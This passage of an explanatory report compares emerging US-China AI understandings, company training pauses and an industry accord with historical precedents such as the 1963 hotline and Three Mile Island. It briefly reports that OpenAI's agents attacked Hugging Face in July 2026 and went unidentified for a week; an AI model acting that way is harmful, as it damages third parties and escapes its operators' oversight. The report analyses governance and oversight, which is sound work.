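| A channel for serious AI incidents | A White House announcement in September | When it will operate, since Bessent still described it in November as something to be established |
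| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's prepared speech, as something he expected | Whether China has agreed, and how much each side would reveal |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's written account of the Shenzhen meeting | What counts as control |
| A human in major military operations | Bessent's television interview | Which operations count, and how anyone would check |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks to reporters | Everything else |

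The military promise is the most specific item in the table, but it does not appear in what China has published. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* found that the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned human control without naming any limit on military systems. The article also notes that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to much more of what armed forces do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

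### The nearest precedents

The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up on 20 June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took about half a day to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The hotline was a teleprinter link, and the written agreement specified its equipment, its cable route and its backup radio route. Leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the Americans explained why their aircraft were flying towards the fighting so that Soviet leaders would not mistake the flight for an attack.

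The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow needed no rules for investigating incidents, because each government knew whether it had launched its own missiles. An AI company may not know what its agents have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese bank, the American government could have had nothing useful to report for a week, and Beijing might well have assumed that the attack was deliberate. A similar channel for AI therefore needs rules that make companies investigate quickly and tell their governments what they find.

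A telephone link also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had a line for such occasions. This incident is a closer precedent than 1963 in one respect, because it involved the same two countries.

The hotline agreement did not make the Partial Test Ban Treaty possible, although the superpowers signed the treaty less than seven weeks later. They had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for almost five years, and the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about both agreements. The timing therefore does little to suggest that a channel for AI incidents would lead to limits on AI.

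The company pauses look most like the moratoria that biologists declared. In both cases the people doing the work stopped temporarily, without a law requiring it, and expected to resume. But the biologists stopped together before anything had gone wrong, while OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped alone, after an accident in its own systems, to fix what had failed. Their pauses are much like an airline grounding its planes after finding a cracked part, and they are not evidence that the companies are willing to do less AI work in general.

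The best comparison for the accord is the American nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Within nine months, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), they took it seriously because they believed that one more accident anywhere could put them all out of business, so each had an interest in how carefully the others behaved. The AI companies have some of that interest, since an attack by one company's agents brings demands for regulation of them all.

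The nuclear companies created a single inspectorate, which compared plants against common standards and showed the results to every chief executive. A federal regulator backed the inspectorate and could shut down a plant, as it did in 1987 after operators in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. Under the accord, each AI company chooses its own auditor, and no federal agency has comparable power over a model. The AI companies have promised to meet and develop shared standards, so they could still build something closer to the nuclear inspectorate.

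As in 1946, when the Baruch Plan failed, there is no agreed limit, but the two governments are further from one now. By then, both had proposed in writing to abolish the bomb, and they disagreed about the order of the steps and the inspections. As of 2026, neither government has proposed a limit on frontier AI to the other.

In another way, the two countries are better placed than the negotiators of 1946. They are talking about incidents and testing methods while the technology is still developing, and neither has a monopoly that the other feels it must break.

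### Adoption, compliance and duration

Governments and companies have adopted measures fairly quickly when they did not prevent anyone from building a more powerful model. Six competing companies signed the accord eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The first conventions after Chernobyl took longer, but they were binding, unlike the accord. Nobody has adopted a limit on how powerful a model can be, and the main proposal for one in Congress is unlikely to pass.

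Restrictions on data centres may be easier to adopt. KJZZ reports that in the midterm elections of November 2026, voters from both parties showed their opposition to the unchecked growth of data centres. They were worried about noise and pollution, not extinction. Nuclear power became expensive in America partly because people opposed new plants, and opposition could make data centres more expensive too. But this would slow AI only where people object, and construction could move elsewhere. Trump wants communities to make developers pay rather than turn them away, and he has said he will not let American companies build abroad.

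There is much less evidence about compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have done what they said in August, but the public has only their own reports. OpenAI's two pauses also show that a company can obey a pause without fixing the problem. The second incident happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so its fixes in August were not enough. Evaluators working inside the companies could check whether a pause was obeyed and whether it worked, if they are free to publish what they find.

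Nobody can judge compliance with the accord until its first deadline passes, and even then auditors will measure each company against controls that it largely designed itself. There is nothing to verify yet between the United States and China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military promise, and an army could break it without any visible sign.

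Duration is the most discouraging part of the record. The AI pauses with a known length lasted weeks, compared with about seven months for gene splicing and a year for bird flu. Longer commitments have weakened as competition grew. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It rewrote that policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), dropped the promise for when it has no significant lead over its competitors. Companies in a close race seldom have such a lead, so the promise now seldom applies in the situation where it would matter most.

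The European Union also eased its restrictions in July 2026, when it postponed most of its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Those rules had been due to take effect within days and will now start in December 2027. The rules for the most powerful models stayed in place. Companies had complained, correctly, that the technical standards weren't ready, but the delay shows that even a binding law can be postponed before it takes effect.

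The understandings between Trump and Xi depend heavily on the two men. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. A later president could ignore anything that exists only as a remark to reporters, and would not have to announce a withdrawal, as the United States did when it left the missile treaties.
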